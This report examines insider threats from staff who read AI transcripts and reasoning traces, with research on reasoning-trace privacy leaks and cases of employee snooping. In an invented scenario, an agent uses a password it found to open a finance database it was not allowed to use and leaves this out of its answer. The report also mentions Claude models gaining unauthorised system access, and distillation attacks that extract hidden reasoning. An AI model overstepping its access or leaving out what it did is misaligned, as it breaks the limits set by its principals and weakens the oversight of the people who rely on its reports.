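# Insider threats from staff who read AI conversations and reasoning traces

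## Who reads AI conversations and reasoning, and why?

AI companies store much of what people type into chatbots and let some employees, contractors and outside partners read part of it. They do this to enforce their rules, investigate faults and security incidents, handle legal matters and improve their models. The text can include health details, unpublished research, business plans and private fears, and the people who wrote it rarely had a human reader in mind. Giving anyone access creates an *insider threat*: the risk that someone with authorised access (here, a person rather than an AI system) causes harm deliberately, through carelessness, or because an outsider bribed or deceived them.

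A *transcript* is the stored record of a conversation or an agent task, including prompts, replies and tool use. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for instance by running code or operating a web browser. Many models also write working text before they answer. The unedited version of that text is the *raw reasoning trace*, which users often see only as a summary or not at all. A *flag*, set by an automated system or a user report, marks a transcript for review. A *reviewer* is any employee, contractor or outside evaluator whose job includes reading transcripts or reasoning traces.

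### From a flag to a human reader

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the fullest account of how a conversation reaches a human reader. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a recent attack, and over several days the questions shift towards how someone might carry out another.

Automated systems scan the exchange first. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI also learns of violations from user reports and notices from outside the company, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

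Once a system flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the suspicious message, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI explains that software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it, and people do write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger. This is a sound reason for human review, but a reviewer needs context to tell a novelist from an attacker, so one flag can expose a good deal of innocent text.

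The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a violation or escalate it for closer study. When an offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal, and someone must then review the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans.

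In a small share of cases, OpenAI's investigators go further and rate the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If the conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. In an August 2025 statement, which Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism, OpenAI wrote only that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm. The April 2026 text drops the "may". OpenAI also describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of a planned attack. This flexibility leaves more to the judgement of the people reading the conversations.

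OpenAI has treated self-harm differently. Apostol (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* that the company was not referring such cases to the police in 2025, on privacy grounds. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot open the conversations.

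Much enforcement involves no human reader. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during conversations. When one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. For some kinds of misuse, Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account.

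### Five kinds of reader

Some of the safety reviewers in the path just described also run their own investigations, in addition to reading what a system sends them. In the job advertisement *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse*, Anthropic seeks someone to review flagged content, decide on enforcement, run "deep-dive investigations" with SQL, a language for searching databases, and look for patterns of abuse in large datasets. The analyst also tracks enforcement on consumer and developer products and helps build routes for reporting harm to outside bodies. The ability to search matters a great deal for insider risk because it lets a person choose what to look at, which someone working through a queue mostly can't do. Anthropic doesn't specify in the advertisement whether the datasets hold full transcripts or only data about them.

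Contractors who rate answers read conversations to help improve the model, so these conversations need not involve any suspicion of wrongdoing. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, judge whether replies from its Gemini chatbot were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to a provider, but the text may still identify the user if, for example, they pasted in a signed letter. OpenAI also sends portions of content to service providers for data annotation (labelling text so that a model can learn from it) and for safety work.

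Engineers read transcripts to find out why something broke. OpenAI permits access to troubleshoot problems that affect the product and to help users who contact support. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* service shows business customers when Anthropic staff have viewed their data, and its documentation gives incident response its own reason code, separate from safety review. An engineer investigating a failure may need technical records and the exact input that caused it, so whose conversation they read depends on where the fault occurred.

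Researchers who study how models behave have reason to read reasoning traces and long agent transcripts, where a model's mistakes or deceptions may show up before they reach the final answer. Published policies give the least detail about this kind of reading. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations to "advance AI safety research" even when the user has opted out of training. The clause covers how Anthropic may use the conversations but doesn't address whether staff may read them, and some of this research doesn't require anyone to. For example, Anthropic has a tool that groups conversations into broad topics so that researchers can study them in bulk. Policies rarely mention reasoning text separately. Anthropic defines the content that Access Transparency covers as prompts and responses,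 and a customer cannot tell from that definition whether a staff member viewing a raw reasoning trace would create a record.

Agent transcripts can also contain more than conversation. When Gemini operates a remote browser, Google collects screen captures, page content and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. Google says that human reviewers see "some of the data" it collects, but does not specify which parts.

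Outside evaluators work for other organisations and examine a company's models or conduct. After Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it announced plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Reviewing such incidents properly would probably require reading what the models wrote and did. Evaluators' terms of access vary by agreement.

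### What current policies allow

The rules depend more on the product than on the company. Consumer accounts are the most open to human reading, and business accounts are generally less so. Separate terms, such as Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, cover developers who use a model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

This report relies on secondhand sources for part of OpenAI's business policy. ConductAtlas captured the clause on API data in July 2026. Usercentrics, a privacy-software company, paraphrased the rules for ChatGPT Enterprise, but its account may be out of date because it uses an older name for a related plan.

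| Product | Who may read | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts (OpenAI) | Authorised staff and service providers | Abuse or security investigations; support and troubleshooting; legal matters; model improvement, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (Usercentrics) | Authorised staff | Resolving incidents; recovering conversations with the user's permission; legal duty |
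| OpenAI API (ConductAtlas) | Authorised staff and specialised contractors | For staff: engineering support, suspected abuse, legal compliance |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic) | Designated Trust & Safety staff; other staff if the user shares a chat as feedback | Enforcing the usage policy; handling feedback |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | Anthropic staff | Safety or policy investigations; incidents affecting the customer |
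| Gemini, personal accounts (Google) | Staff and service providers | Rating and improving answers; safety; enforcing the terms |
| Gemini in Google Workspace (Google) | Nobody outside the customer's organisation without permission | Whatever the customer permits |
| Gemini API, unpaid (Google) | Human reviewers | Quality and product improvement |
| Gemini API, paid (Google) | Not stated | Google logs prompts only to detect violations and make required legal disclosures |

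People may still read a user's conversations after the user opts out of training. Opting out in ChatGPT removes only one of OpenAI's four reasons for access. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public. Once a reviewer has handled a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google has since revised its notice to clarify that human reviewers do not use temporary chats to improve its AI, a change ConductAtlas recorded on 1 July 2026.

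Staff may also read conversations that users send as feedback. A Claude user who sends Anthropic a conversation with a complaint agrees to let staff read it. In Workspace, Google's suite of office software, a user who rates an answer can also share the prompt, the output and the source material, such as an email or a document. Google may keep that feedback for up to 18 months. An employee who reports a bad summary could therefore send a confidential document outside the organisation with two clicks, even though Google's policy otherwise keeps its reviewers from reading it.

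Some people at business customers can also read their colleagues' AI conversations. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI changed its enterprise terms on 28 May 2026 to let a customer's administrators view, export and delete workspace users' conversations. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic lets the organisation's Primary Owner request data exports that may contain members' chats. An employee's manager may well be more likely to read their conversations than anyone at the AI company is.

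For developers, whether staff can read their content depends largely on whether the provider stores it. OpenAI by default keeps API prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can keep their content out of those logs, for example through zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI can withdraw that option for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it may then retain content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Under every setting, if a scan detects possible child sexual abuse in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.

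Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required organisations that previously had zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use its most capable models. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but an approved reviewer can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the latest additions, both from 9 November 2026, and describes a temporary exemption for some customers using the Fable models.

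### What the companies leave out

None of these policies gives the number of people with access. OpenAI refers to "a limited number" of authorised personnel, and Anthropic to "a small set of approved reviewers". Google describes the chats that people read as "a subset", without giving the proportion. The policies also omit how many transcripts a typical reviewer opens in a week and how often a flag is mistaken.

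In September 2025, Apostol reported complaints that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained its reviewers or how they decided to escalate a case. The April 2026 statement fills some of these gaps by setting out the stages and mentioning structured criteria, but OpenAI did not publish the criteria.

Some business customers can count how many times staff have viewed their data. Anthropic offers eligible organisations that use its API a service called Access Transparency, whose records give the time of each view, the reason for it and the team involved, but not the employee's name. The service does not cover Claude's consumer plans or its Team and Enterprise chat products, so people who use those have no comparable way to learn whether anyone at Anthropic has read what they wrote.

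## What harm could a reader do, and why are reasoning traces especially sensitive?

A reviewer can harm a user by using their conversation for some purpose other than the review, or by letting it reach someone who would. Reading it only to make a fair decision does the user little harm.

### What a reader might want

The mildest motive is curiosity. A reviewer might recognise a name in the queue, or an investigator with a search tool might look up a former partner, a neighbour or an actor. The reader may never repeat what they learned, but the person has still lost control of something they perhaps told nobody else. Employees at other technology companies have used their access to private data in this way.

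A reader who wants to harm someone can learn from a transcript where that person lives, what frightens them and when they will be alone. An extortionist needs a secret and a way to contact its owner, and people give chatbots both. Someone who sells personal data does not need a particular target. Buyers usually want quantity, so the seller has reason to copy many records, which is easier for an auditor to notice than a single look-up.

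Work accounts hold source code, contracts and unpublished results. A reader could sell this material to a competitor or trade shares on it. A spy working for a state might look for the same material, and also for the conversations of officials, exiled dissidents or weapons scientists. Companies saw the danger to their own material early, and Samsung and Northrop Grumman both set policies on their employees' use of ChatGPT and similar tools, according to *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2023).

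An automated system picks out dangerous technical content for the reviewers who handle weapons and hacking cases. Their queue may gather hazardous material that an outsider would struggle to find in one place, including replies the model should have refused to give. A reviewer could copy it for their own use or for someone else's.

A reviewer can also do damage without copying anything. They might dismiss a valid flag because the offender is a friend, has paid them, or has their political sympathy. They might also escalate a harmless conversation out of spite. A wrongly banned user can appeal, but nobody appeals a dismissed flag. Reviewers also rightly dismiss many flags, so a corrupt dismissal can look much like an ordinary one.

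### Malicious, careless, bribed and deceived insiders

d'Aliberti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of insider, both with approved access. A *malicious* insider intends to abuse it. A *careless* insider means no harm but uses or leaks information in ways nobody intended. By the figures they cite, insiders account for 55% of cybersecurity incidents, and 43% of those are inadvertent. That works out at roughly 31% of all incidents for deliberate insiders and 24% for careless ones. The figures come from an earlier source and cover cybersecurity generally, so they are only a loose guide to AI companies, but they do suggest that a defence aimed purely at thieves would miss a lot.

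d'Aliberti and colleagues expect truly malicious insiders to go after high-impact targets, such as training sets and stored inference data (what users send to a model, and what it returns). Their concern is that so much sensitive text sits within reach of a few people.

An outsider who wants a transcript may find it easier to bribe or deceive someone with access than to break in, which creates two more kinds of insider. A *bribed* insider knowingly breaks the rules for payment, as some customer-support contractors have done. A *deceived* insider believes the request is proper, perhaps because the caller is posing as a colleague.

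Insider threats differ in who, if anyone, chooses the victim. Malicious insiders acting alone choose their own victims, and the choice may help identify them, as when a reviewer opens an ex-husband's conversations. When an outsider bribes or deceives a reviewer, the outsider chooses, and the reviewer may have no visible connection to the victim. A careless leak exposes whoever is in the file. These categories can overlap. Someone who gives in to blackmail acts knowingly but hardly freely, and a reviewer who is careless at one time can be bribed at another.

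### What the reasoning adds to the answer

A reader of a raw reasoning trace may find private facts that the model left out of its answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 13 models, the largest with more than 600 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training).

The main test used 20 invented people, each with a profile of 26 facts such as name, age and health conditions. The researchers combined these with eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and asked the models whether they should share a given fact in each one, for a total of 4,160 questions. For example, a doctor has good reason to know a patient's age, but a restaurant doesn't. The researchers also told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

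The models mostly did not follow that instruction. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real private value, and the share was close to half for six of the eight.

Longer reasoning made three models look more private to anyone who read only their answers, but more of their traces used private data. When Green and colleagues increased the models' reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, and the share of traces using private data rose by 12.35 points.

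These leaks matter less than the percentages suggest when a reviewer can also read the prompt, as reviewers often can. The researchers examined 100 leaking traces by hand and classed about three-quarters of the leaks as repetition of a single fact that the model had received. A reviewer who has already seen the profile learns nothing new when the trace repeats an age from it. Repetition does harm when someone sees the trace without the prompt, or when redaction (masking names and other identifying details) covers the prompt and the answer but misses the reasoning. In a long agent transcript, the trace may also save a snooper from searching, since the model has already picked out the facts that matter.

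The study used invented people and tested only open models, partly because many commercial providers do not expose raw traces. Its percentages may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports similar results for protected records about other people, where earlier work had looked at users' own data. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut leaks in answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies exposed something in either the answer or the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers but still exposed them in half its replies when traces were included. The larger of two Gemma 4 models did much better than the smaller, at 3% against 16%, though two models are too few to show that size is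 the reason.

Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference in that study either. Most of the models also reasoned in English and sometimes reproduced German, French or Italian records in translation. A redaction tool that looks for the original wording could miss a translated copy.

Reasoning can also produce private facts that nobody typed. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 tasks each, in which scattered pieces of information could be combined to reach a sensitive conclusion. Switching reasoning on reduced the average leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. For one model, GLM-5.1, the conclusion leaked in 82.7% of answers but 89.8% of traces. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning makes a model better both at combining the pieces and at keeping the result out of its reply. High rates are expected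 because the benchmark was built around such combinations, so they are weak evidence of how often these leaks happen in ordinary use.

For insider risk, I would expect inference to matter more than repetition, because it gives even a reviewer with the whole transcript something new.

An inference can also be wrong. If a model infers from someone's calendar that they are seriously ill, a reader who repeats the inference may do harm whether or not it is true.

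Agent transcripts contain messages to other AI agents as well as reasoning, and these messages can also leak sensitive information. *Loose Lips* (2026) paired seven sending models with five receiving models and found that the senders that shared more of the information a task required also disclosed more that they should have withheld. The reasoning versions of the Qwen models generally leaked more in these messages, but the results from one pair of small models led the researchers to conclude that reasoning alone does not determine how much a model leaks.

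An obvious remedy is to remove private details from the trace before anyone reads it. Green and colleagues replaced private values in the trace before the model wrote its answer. This made the answers slightly more private, by 3.13 points on average, but reduced the models' usefulness by 8.13 points. A company could avoid that loss of usefulness by masking a copy for reviewers after the model has finished, but it would still need a filter that catches the private details. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters, from simple rules to language models acting as judges, and found that none was best overall. The judge that caught the most leaks and the tool that best reduced serious leaks both failed badly on some models' style of reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1's.

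### Why a rival would want the traces

A raw reasoning trace can be worth stealing even when it contains nothing private, because a competitor can train a model on it. In this technique, called *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains a weaker model (the student) to make each successive word of those replies more probable. If the replies include reasoning traces, the student learns from the steps the teacher took, including false starts, as well as from its final answers.

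Distillation is a standard and generally legal technique that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. But a useful dataset can be small. In a 2024 project described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to assemble 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of an Alibaba model.

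Developers therefore have a commercial reason to show users a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Privacy is another reason. Safety is a third, and Green and colleagues cite earlier studies in which open reasoning models often wrote harmful content in their traces while giving safe answers. But hiding raw traces makes them scarcer, and so more valuable, while some staff can still open them. It also leaves users unable to check what a model wrote about them before a reviewer reads it.

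American developers say rivals have already tried to obtain their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It alleges that Moonshot, in a later phase, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek accounted for only a little over 150,000 of the exchanges, but it also sought reasoning steps, The Decoder reported. Anthropic has since added tools to detect attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

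In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It lists the extraction of reasoning among their advanced tactics, and advises American developers to watch for suspicious accounts and to alter replies subtly when they suspect distillation. If developers follow that advice, unaltered copies from inside the company become even more attractive to anyone trying to distill their models.

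The Chinese government rejected the charges. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the same state-run newspaper, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment.

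Moonshot employee Randy Xia had answered an earlier White House accusation in July with a joke. He said that Anthropic's Fable model was released on 1 July and Moonshot's K3 on 15 July, and suggested that building a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers said at the time that the evidence against Moonshot was lacking.

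The agencies' September advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was publicly released until later in 2025. The advisory also claims that distillation is the core of the strategy of the companies it names, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

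Anthropic and the agencies describe rivals who obtained text from outside, through fraudulent accounts, resellers and shared subscriptions. These accusations include no public case of staff leaking traces, but they don't rule out that an insider has supplied a rival. The evidence behind them would not readily reveal one. Anthropic attributed the campaigns partly through network addresses and the technical details of requests, and an employee who copied traces from a review tool would not appear in customer traffic.

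An insider could hardly match the volume of the outside campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, according to WDEZ, a US radio station. But a reviewer could supply the unedited reasoning that those customers could not see, and the Shanghai project suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can be useful.

### One transcript, four kinds of insider

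At Brantwick, an invented packaging company, the finance director's assistant asks an AI agent to prepare the director's briefing for Thursday's board meeting and move any appointments that clash. The agent reads the calendar and a shared folder. It finds a password in an old set-up note and uses it to open a finance database, which nobody had told it to do. An automated system flags the transcript for possible unauthorised access.

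In its final answer, the agent reports only that the briefing is ready and the supplier call is now on Friday. The raw reasoning trace repeats the password. It also includes Brantwick's plan to buy a competitor, Oxcombe, at well above the current share price, and the date of the announcement. The agent also notes in the trace that the director visits a hospital every second Tuesday. It concludes that the visits are probably for chemotherapy, a word nobody at Brantwick had typed, and leaves those appointments alone.

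To judge the flag, a reviewer needs to know that the agent used a password without permission. The unedited transcript also shows them the password itself, the price of the takeover and the reason for the hospital visits, none of which they need for that judgment.

| Insider | Password | Merger plan | Health detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Enters Brantwick's database | Buys Oxcombe shares before the announcement | Threatens to tell the board |
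| Careless | Pastes it into a fault report that many colleagues can open | Mentions the takeover to a friend | Leaves the director's name in a training example |
| Bribed | Passes it to a criminal group | Sends it to a rival bidder | Gives it to someone who wants leverage over the director |
| Deceived | Sends it to a caller posing as Brantwick's IT department | Sends the transcript to a supposed company lawyer | Confirms it to a supposed colleague |

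Any of the four might also mishandle the flag. A careless reviewer could look only at the harmless final answer and close the case. A bribed one could close it on purpose, so that Brantwick never learns that its password is exposed. A rival AI company might pay for the trace even without the three secrets, because it shows how a capable agent plans its work.

The damage would last for different lengths of time. Brantwick can change the password within minutes of learning about the leak. The merger plan is worth much less to a trader once the company announces the deal. The director can never make the diagnosis private again.

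## What have employees done with private data they could open?

Employees of Google, Uber, Twitter and the camera maker Ring have used their access to look up colleagues, a reporter, political dissidents and teenagers they had befriended. They looked at emails, car journeys, account details and home camera footage, not AI conversations. But most of them were engineers or managers whose jobs gave them wide access to other people's data, as some jobs at AI companies do now.

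The evidence in these cases varies in strength. A jury convicted one of the two Twitter employees, but the other left the country before prosecutors charged him. Most of what the public knows about the Ring case comes from allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and Ring settled without admitting or denying them. The Google case rests on press reports that the company only partly confirmed.

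### Snooping on people they knew

In July 2010 Google dismissed David Barksdale, a site reliability engineer, whose job was to keep its services running. Barksdale had met teenagers through a computer club in Seattle. According to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*, parents and children complained that he had used Google's data to harass four minors, including a 15-year-old boy he had befriended. He had also boasted that he could access most users' personal communications.

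Gawker broke the story that September, reporting that the spying had gone on for months before anyone told the company (quoted in pogowasright.org, 2010). Google confirmed dismissing Barksdale for breaking its privacy policies but would not comment on whether the allegations were true, according to ITPro's *Google fires engineer for breaking privacy policy*. Google also confirmed dismissing one other employee for a similar breach and promised to monitor staff more closely.

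Barksdale's job gave him access to customers' accounts, so a rule limiting access to people with a business need might not have stopped him. Google needed a way to notice that an engineer was opening particular teenagers' accounts for no technical reason.

The FTC described a longer period of snooping in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) against Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018. Ring sells internet-connected doorbells and cameras, and customers put the indoor ones in bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. The FTC alleged that until September 2017 Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, open every customer's recordings whether or not their work required it. An engineer working on a floodlight camera might have needed some outdoor footage, but could also watch people in their bedrooms. Until July 2017 nothing stopped staff from downloading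 the videos and sharing them.

Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. He often spent an hour or more a day on this, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam". Ring's systems did not detect him, but a female colleague found out and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him.

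The supervisor's first answer would sound even more plausible at an AI company, where a reviewer's whole job may be to open hundreds of strangers' conversations. The employee was caught because of his choice of victims, which a log that counted only the number of videos would not have shown.

Ring tightened access to customers' videos in stages, but the misconduct continued. In September 2017 it began requiring customer service agents to get customers' consent before viewing their videos, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access. In January 2018 an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her stored videos. In February 2018 Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. In May 2018 another employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband.

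In February 2019, Ring barred most staff from viewing customers' videos without their consent. A whistleblower later told the company that a former employee had given people Ring devices, watched their videos without their knowledge, and taken copies when he left in September 2019. If the whistleblower was right, this continued for seven months after Ring introduced the consent rule, its strictest limit on access.

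### Tracking critics

In November 2014 the BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan took an Uber car to the company's New York office to interview its general manager there, and found him waiting for her as she got out. *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations* (Gibson, 2014) reports BuzzFeed's finding that he had tracked her while she was working on a story about Uber. He had used "God View", a system widely available to corporate staff that showed the location of Uber's cars and waiting customers. Bhuiyan might never have known about the tracking if he had not come out to meet her. Uber investigated and eventually disciplined him.

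The Saudi government recruited insiders at Twitter. The fullest account is in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with influential users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Binasaker first asked him to have the prince's account verified, an ordinary request for someone in Abouammo's job.

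That December, in London, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. Binasaker then sent him a dossier claiming that the account broke Saudi law. Over the next few weeks Abouammo repeatedly opened the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address, which can help locate someone. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. He sent the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

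Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men. The trial judge found a good deal of circumstantial evidence, but no direct evidence, that Abouammo had passed on what he saw. The jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, though the appeals court later ordered a new sentencing.

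In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Abouammo on one charge, over a fake invoice he had sent to the FBI. The Court found that prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, rather than in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The dispute did not concern whether he had looked up dissidents.

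Ali Alzabarah, the second Twitter employee, opened far more accounts. Like Barksdale, he was a site reliability engineer, and nothing in his job required him to open user accounts. The criminal complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *Insider Threats* (2019), alleges that he opened the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015, beginning within a week of a trip to meet Saudi officials. Saudi police had filed emergency requests with Twitter for data on at least 33 of those accounts, so he may have been collecting data that the government had also requested officially. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, meaning permission left over from earlier rules.

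Abouammo told the FBI that he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials. An outsider who bribes one employee can evidently use them to find another with more to offer.

Twitter learned about Alzabarah in late 2015, when Western intelligence agencies warned it that the Saudis were grooming him. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that after managers confronted him, he left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. He then went to work for Mohammed bin Salman's foundation. When prosecutors announced charges in 2019, they believed he was still in Saudi Arabia.

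The two men looked up contact details, which can endanger an anonymous critic more than the contents of any message. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross aid worker, because of a satirical Twitter account. He has since disappeared. In summarizing her testimony, the appeals court did not explain how the authorities identified him.

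Another Saudi dissident, Omar Abdulaziz, sued Twitter in 2019 for failing to keep Saudi agents out of his account. A divided appeals court rejected his negligence claims in November 2024 because he had reason to discover them by 2016 and California's two-year limit had run out before he sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024). By the court's reasoning, the limit also ran out before prosecutors charged anyone.

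### How closely companies watched their staff

On 18 November 2014, as news about God View spread, Uber said in a statement that data security specialists were monitoring and auditing access to riders' and drivers' accounts "on an ongoing basis". The FTC later alleged in its *Complaint* against Uber that this was false or misleading.

Uber built an automated monitoring system that December but did not design or staff it to handle thousands of employees and temporary workers. It stopped using the system in about August 2015 and started building another. From then until May 2016, it did not follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse, and for roughly the first six months it monitored access only to the accounts of certain prominent people, such as its executives. Uber relied on employees to report colleagues who misused other accounts.

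Uber was negotiating with New York during the same months. In the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement dated January 2016, Uber stated that it had limited employees' access to riders' personal information and had begun to audit that access. If the FTC's dates are right, Uber was then routinely checking only look-ups of accounts belonging to its executives and a few others. The Attorney General accepted the settlement partly because of what Uber had told the office, and a regulator who relies on a company's own statements can easily miss such a gap.

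Uber also paid New York $20,000 for being slow to report a separate breach, in which an outsider obtained drivers' licence numbers. That was the only violation the Attorney General found, though some news reports described the payment as a fine for God View. The breach began when an engineer accidentally published an access key. According to the FTC, all of Uber's engineers and programs shared one key with full control over its cloud storage until about September 2014. Uber could not have told from a log of that key's use which engineer had opened a file.

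Ward Spangenberg, a former forensic investigator at Uber, stated in a sworn declaration that employees had been able to track politicians, celebrities and their own former partners. He and four other former security professionals told Reveal, an investigative news organisation, that after the company's 2014 assurances, thousands of employees could still see where and when customers travelled. Michael Sierchio, one of the four, said that employees could look up an ex with only a flimsy justification and without anyone's approval.

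According to Spangenberg, Uber had some controls. A pop-up message warned employees that the company was monitoring them, but few took it seriously. Uber's system flagged searches for customers on a list of "MVPs", which did not protect other customers. An audit team looked for unusual activity and referred offenders for dismissal, but Spangenberg thought a knowledgeable employee could avoid it indefinitely.

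Uber told Reveal that it had dismissed "fewer than 10" employees for improper access. The company said that many staff needed the data to give refunds or investigate accidents, and that unauthorised employees could no longer get access by clicking through the pop-up. Security executive John Flynn conceded in an email to staff, which Fortune (2016) obtained, that Uber had not always got everything right.

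Spangenberg was suing Uber for age discrimination and retaliation, and the company denied his claims. He also left about a month after the New York settlement, so he saw little of its effect, though Sierchio stayed until June 2016. But their account of Uber's weak monitoring largely matches the FTC's.

A more recent dispute concerns whether WhatsApp could have detected misuse at all. Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in 2025. According to CyberScoop, Baig claims that a security exercise with Meta's central team found that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data. He alleges that they could move or steal it "without detection or audit trail", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The claim does not imply that engineers could read messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them end to end.

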